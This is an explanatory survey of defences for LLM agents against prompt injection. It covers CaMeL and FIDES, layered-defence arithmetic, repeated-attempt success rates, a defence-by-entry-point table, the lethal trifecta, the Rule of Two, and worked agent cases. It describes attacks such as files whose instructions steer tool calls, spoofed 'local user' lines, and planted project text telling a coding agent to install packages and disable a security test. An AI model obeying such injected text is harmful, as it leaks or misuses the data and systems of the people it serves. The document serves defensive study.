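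*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows how much CaMeL depends on its policy checks. In a rerun with the checks off, a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents determined which tools the program called. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

A few of CaMeL's recorded failures are probably benchmark errors. According to the same study, AgentDojo's text matching counted one travel attack in CaMeL's original evaluation as successful, although it only involved quoting a hotel review. In AutoDojo's tests, attacks on CaMeL succeeded at most 1.8% of the time on any of the five models, and all the successes were in travel tasks.

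FIDES has had less of this kind of testing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version had an optional extra check, in which one model examined a web page's code and another examined a screenshot. When the researchers attacked their own system, both of their attacks got past this check. The models struggled to tell a fake cookie notice from a genuine one without also blocking harmless pages. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the number of tokens an undefended agent uses in total, and the FIDES version added 29.6 times that number.

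### Which layer stopped the attack?

A single success rate doesn't show whether the model refused an attack or whether other software blocked it. An operator needs to know, because an attacker who finds a more persuasive wording may remove the first obstacle and leave the second in place. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, separates four outcomes:

- the model refuses, or does only the harmless part of the task
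- the model starts the attack and stops by itself
- the model carries out the attack, but the agent's software blocks it
- the attack succeeds

Han recorded everything that passed between agent and model in 1,000 cases, covering 15 combinations of agent software and model. In each case, another agent sent the target a task that would install a data-stealing program. Han designed the attacks to produce a spread of outcomes, so the success rates can't be used to rank the products. The method would suit testing CaMeL or Progent, but Han did not test either.

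One defence from this work is a written label telling the model that a message comes from an untrusted agent. In a follow-up with 1,200 trials, *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) found that the share of attacks the model at least partly carried out fell by 56 to 61 percentage points with a strongly worded label. The benefit shrank when the attacker added a line making the message appear to come from the local user. The label is only more text for the model to weigh, so an attacker who knows about it can write a competing claim. The labels in FIDES don't have this weakness, because ordinary software checks them.

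### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Anthropic's attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5, which rise from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred, come from an adaptive attacking system built by the security company Gray Swan. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

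1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would give a 38% chance of at least one success after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured figures are lower, and far lower after a hundred attempts. This is probably because some targets are easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easy targets succeed in the first few attempts, so most later attempts are made on the harder ones.

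A simple model with two groups of targets fits the figures well. In this model, 37% of targets resist every attempt, and each attempt on the others has a 7.5% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is then 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Other models would fit too, including ones where no target is completely safe and the success rate keeps rising after a hundred attempts. Three figures are too few to tell which model is right, but the difference matters to a company whose inbox accepts unlimited email.

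Newer models resist fixed attacks better. In the false-data study, 0.2% of ordinary injections succeeded against GPT-5.2 with no added defence. In AutoDojo's tests of undefended models, 0.3% of fixed attacks and 1.8% of adaptive ones succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 6.9% and 8.7% against GPT-5.4-mini. Attacks on the older GPT-4o-mini succeeded more than half the time.

But the figures for adaptive attacks come from a search of only six rounds. GPT-5 Mini also resisted every fixed attack, yet a longer search succeeded against it in 75% of cases. And resisting instructions doesn't help much against false data, which still fooled GPT-5.2 in many cases.

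### If nobody can solve it, does a lower rate help?

OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Narisetty and colleagues. They and David C agree, but they don't conclude that training and filtering are worthless. Nasr and colleagues defeated every detector they tested, but still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

A few dozen templates account for nearly all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on public web pages, so a filter that recognises only known wordings could stop most of the injections an agent meets there today. It would be less effective if attackers were willing to write new injections for a particular agent, as they might be for one with access to invoices.

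A lower success rate also makes a persistent attacker easier to catch. An attacker needs about 20 attempts on average if one email in 20 works, and about 200 if one in 200 works. Each failure is another chance for somebody to notice and block the sender. This helps only if the company logs refused actions and someone reads the log.

Attackers who don't care which company they rob can avoid that problem by sending one email to each of 10,000 companies. Cutting the success rate from 5% to 0.5% would then reduce the number of victims from about 500 to 50, but each of the 50 would still lose whatever its agent had permission to send.

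## Which defences should be combined, and what does each add?

A company needs defences that act at different points, because making attacks succeed less often doesn't reduce what each victim loses. In *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, Xu and Chen (2026) trace an attack from the text an agent reads to the agent's tool calls, its stored state and then other systems. They find that many defences protect only one of these stages. For example, two filters on incoming email leave the later stages unprotected.

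### Seven defences at six entry points

The table applies each defence to the accounts agent. In every row, an attacker has used text at the entry point to request something the clerk doesn't want, such as sending an invoice to a new address. "Blocks" means ordinary software stops the action, if the company has set it up correctly. "Limits damage" means the attack may go ahead but can do less harm, and "may detect" means the result depends on a model's judgement. The entries are based on how each defence works, not on test results.

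| Entry point | Sandbox | Checking models | Access control at the source | Data labels | Memory controls | Per-action authorisation | Agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's turn | Limits damage: scripts reach few files and servers | May detect: but pasted text can pass for the clerk's wishes | Limits damage: only this clerk's records | No effect: pasted text counts as trusted | Limits damage: the agent can't save the instruction | Blocks: fixed rules apply to clerks too | Limits damage: the token carries only this clerk's rights |
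| Retrieved documents and web pages | Limits damage: scripts can't contact unknown servers | May detect: a screen can read the page first | Limits damage: hostile text can't widen access | Blocks: the page can't supply a recipient | Limits damage: the attack ends with the session | Blocks: the recipient must match the database | Limits damage: the token covers only this task |
| Tool results | Limits damage: but the mail tool still works | May detect: the action may not fit the request | Limits damage: the database still filters rows | Blocks: if each field has the right label | Limits damage: attack A can't become attack B | Blocks: wording doesn't affect the rule | Limits damage: the token soon expires |
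| Tool descriptions and skills | Limits damage: if the add-on runs inside it | May detect: the resulting call may look odd | Limits damage: unless the add-on has its own access | No effect: the planning model has to read them | No effect: the software reloads them every session | Limits damage: the add-on's own code may bypass the check | Limits damage: a stolen token works on one service |
| Stored memory | Limits damage: but memory survives a rebuild | May detect: best when the agent saves the entry | Limits damage: less if clerks share a memory | Blocks: if the label stays with the entry | Blocks: if the agent can save only fixed settings | Blocks: the rule applies in every session | Limits damage: but each session gets a new token |
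| Messages from other agents | Limits damage: if each agent has its own sandbox | May detect: unless the checker takes them for the user's words | Limits damage: if the database knows which clerk is behind the request | Blocks: if the label travels with the message | Limits damage: later sessions start clean | Blocks: it doesn't matter who passed on the request | Limits damage: stops forgeries but not hijacked senders |

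Per-action authorisation blocks attacks at more entry points than any other defence, but only where its rules cover the value the attacker wants to change. An email to the right customer with the attacker's bank details in the body would still get through. None of the seven defences reliably stops the agent from telling the clerk something false.

No defence in the table fully blocks a hostile add-on, because it can both influence the model and run its own code, so the company has to control what it installs. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body, some developers offer directories of vetted tools, and operators can try anything else in a sandbox before giving it real data. Updates need approval too, since they may let a tool that could only read data send it as well.

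Some defences depend on others. Access control, for example, needs agent identity to apply a clerk's limits. Labels and per-action rules both stop attack A, so a company that can list its permitted recipients in advance may not need labels for that purpose.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Few companies will install all seven, and two short rules help to decide which agents need the most protection. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining these capabilities:

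- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate externally that could carry stolen data

An agent with all three can read a stranger's instruction, collect the data and send it away. Removing any one of them prevents this attack. The ability to send data out is easy to overlook, because an agent can leak data by loading an image or showing the user a link whose web address contains the data. Willison lists 17 cases in commercial products and says that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. People who connect tools from different suppliers have no vendor to do this.

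The trifecta covers only data theft, but a hijacked agent could also delete files or place orders. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these too. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

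If a task needs all three, the agent must not run autonomously: a person must approve its actions, or the operator must have another reliable way to validate them. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, saw a strong case that this was the best practical advice available at the time.

Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the contents of the inbox. Its designers could drop [A] by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or drop [B] by keeping it away from sensitive data. They could also restrict [C] by letting it write only to trusted recipients or send a draft only after a person has checked it.

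The rule counts properties per session, so memory complicates it. In attack B, the agent could read the hostile email in a session without a mail tool and send the invoice three weeks later in a session that reads nothing from outside. Each session would seem to satisfy the rule, but Meta requires the new session to start with a fresh context, and a context that loads old preferences isn't fresh. Designers should therefore count memory as untrustworthy input unless they know who wrote it.

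A more basic objection is that people want agents because they combine all three capabilities. An SC Media article by a writer at the security company Sophos argues that pilot projects fail when companies restrict agents too heavily. Meta concedes that some popular uses won't fit the rule, such as background work where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

The objection is weaker for agents with a narrow job. The accounts agent starts with all three capabilities, but if it can write only to the customer's address on file, it resembles Meta's assistant with trusted recipients. It then satisfies the rule and can still send invoices. A personal assistant has to write to new people, so a fixed list of recipients would make it much less useful.

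David C recommends a stricter principle, taken from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. After reading a stranger's email, the accounts agent could do only what the company would let a stranger do. This stops attack A but, like Biba's principle, it also stops the agent from sending the day's invoices after it has read the inbox.

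### Three layers and a thousand attempts

Suppose a company relies on layers that each stop some attacks. The model obeys 5% of injections, the checking model misses 30% of the resulting actions, and the policy permits 10% of the actions that reach it. If the failures are independent, the share of attacks that succeed is

0.05 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.0015, or 0.15%

This looks like strong protection, but an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are also independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 is

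1 − (1 − 0.0015)^1000 ≈ 0.78, or 78%

A second checker that also missed 30% would reduce this to about 36%. The reduction would be smaller if the two models tended to miss the same attacks.

If the failures fully coincide, every injection that the model follows also gets past the checker and the policy. The success rate is then 5%, the same as with no checker or policy, and an attacker has a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

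Attackers can move a system towards that worse case. The policy's 10% is an average over many kinds of action, but an attacker who knows the rules will choose one the policy allows. The policy then stops nothing, and 1.5% of attacks succeed even if the model and the checker fail independently.

Closing a channel that the agent could use to send data outside the company cuts the chance of a leak by that route to zero, however many times an attacker tries. The company still has to find every such channel, and a software bug could reopen one.

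This difference is why Willison calls a product that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly separates enforced controls from advisory checks, such as a reviewing model. It says advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. The Frontier Model Forum also advises against relying on detection alone, but it values classifiers as a supplement because strict rules alone may limit an agent too much.

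To decide which defences to install first, a company can work out the most serious outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. OpenAI calls this the agent's "maximum completed effect". A spending limit may not be enough to control it. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are both permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

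### A coding agent

OpenAI describes a developer who asks an agent to fix a bug in a private project. The project contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test.

A sandbox around the whole agent should come first, since the agent runs too many different commands for anyone to write a rule for each. The network should be off or limited to an allow-list, the agent's settings files should be read-only, and the sandbox should contain no publishing keys. Rules in the code repository should come next. They let the agent propose a change but not merge or release it, and they block unapproved packages. A checking model can then review requests to leave the sandbox, which developers would otherwise tend to approve without much thought.

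Hiding a password from an agent that has to use it may not be enough. SC Media points out that if the agent writes its own web requests, it could get a generic proxy to attach the password to a request sent to the attacker's server. A safer tool lets the agent choose only an operation and its parameters, while a separate program builds the request and adds the password.

Developers work somewhat more slowly because they have to approve new packages and websites, some programs won't run in the sandbox, and the agent can't release a fix overnight. The main remaining risk is that a reviewer accepts proposed code with a subtle flaw. The agent could also leak source code through an approved service, as in the NemoClaw demonstrations.

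Meta instead tries to keep hostile text away from an internal coding agent that can change live systems. It filters everything the agent reads according to who wrote it, and people review content that the filter blocks by mistake. In OpenAI's example, the hostile text is already inside a private project. That is the safer assumption for most companies, because private projects often contain public packages and bug reports that staff have copied from customers. An author filter also wouldn't suit an agent like Cline's, whose job was to read strangers' bug reports.

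### An agent that answers from company documents

This agent answers employees' questions from contracts, policies and old emails, some of which outsiders wrote. The first defence should be a permission check at retrieval, run under the employee's identity, so that the agent can find only documents the employee may read.

The company should then close the routes by which data could leave. The agent needs no mail tool or general web access, and its chat window shouldn't load images or show links whose addresses the model has written. The EchoLeak attack got past Copilot's restrictions on links, so the company should test the chat window's restrictions carefully. If employees need some web pages, the company could restrict web access instead of removing it. Meta suggests limiting a travel assistant to addresses returned by trusted sources, and the Frontier Model Forum describes systems that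 automatically fetch only addresses already publicly indexed.

With these controls, the agent has [A] and [B] but not [C]. Labels and per-action rules would add little, because the agent can only search and answer. It also doesn't need long-term memory, and leaving that out removes an entry point.

Employees have to forward answers and do web searches themselves. The agent will also miss some useful documents if it refuses those without access labels. A planted document can still make an answer false, and the Rule of Two isn't meant to prevent that. Showing the source passage, and whether it came from outside the company, would give the employee a chance to notice.

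*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure and puts information retrieval in the lowest, where people can easily verify the results. That tier suits an agent that answers questions about holiday rules. An agent that searches confidential documents belongs in a higher tier because it could leak a contract and, as OpenAI points out, a company can't always undo a disclosure.

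### A personal assistant with email and memory

The assistant reads strangers' emails, can access its owner's private information and sends messages, so it has all three properties. The first control should let it send messages by itself only to addresses the owner has approved, and make it save all others as drafts.

The same rule should apply to replies. If the assistant can automatically answer anyone who writes in, an attacker can simply ask it for private information. Restricting the assistant to replies would not prevent this, because the attacker would be a permitted recipient.

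Some emails should never reach the assistant. In an example from Willison, a stranger's message asks an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset emails and then delete them. The mail software can hide password-reset emails from the assistant and refuse its requests to delete emails permanently.

Next, the assistant should store only a fixed set of preferences in memory, or record the source of each entry and ask the owner before saving anything from an email. Labels are more useful here than in the other two cases, because nobody can list in advance everything an assistant may have to do. A checking model can look for drafts that don't fit the owner's request.

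The owner has to approve the first message to each new contact, can't leave the assistant to clear the inbox overnight, and has to enter changes of address by hand. Some risk remains even with approval. Discussing a similar agent that drafts replies to customers, OpenAI points out that approving each message doesn't undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or stop a leak by another permitted route. An attacker who takes over a friend's email account would be writing from an approved address, so the assistant could reply without the owner's approval.

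This is the hardest of the three agents to secure. David C says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM. Someone whose inbox contains medical or legal correspondence might reasonably give the assistant a separate mailbox and a calendar instead of access to that inbox.

### Official and industry guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is more restrictive than any of these selections. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive task is worth doing, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

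Taken literally, the agencies' advice rules out the accounts agent, the personal assistant and any agent that searches confidential contracts. OpenAI instead recommends starting with a clearly defined purpose and expanding an agent's access as evidence builds up that the limits work. OpenAI sells agents, so it benefits from wider use, while the agencies don't pay for the work that companies choose not to automate. The agencies' advice is the better default for a company that hasn't tested its controls, but it is harder to justify for an agent that can send an invoice only to the customer who owes the money.

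They agree more closely on how to grant access. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a purchasing agent with wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. The company checked the agent's permissions only when it installed it. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. A separate decision on each payment would have given the company a chance to stop this, and OpenAI also recommends separate decisions for consequential actions.

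Singapore's Cyber Security Agency identifies harmful actions and the disclosure of sensitive data as the two main risks, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). This supports the broader scope of the Rule of Two, since the trifecta covers only disclosure.

Guidance differs most on human approval. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre calls for explicit approval before an agent sends any external email, deletes data, runs code or makes a payment. Under that rule, the accounts agent would need approval for every invoice, and a coding agent would be almost unusable. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals which users passively click through may create only an illusion of oversight. Asking only about new recipients and irreversible actions would keep requests rare enough for people to read, but fixed rules would have to handle everything else.
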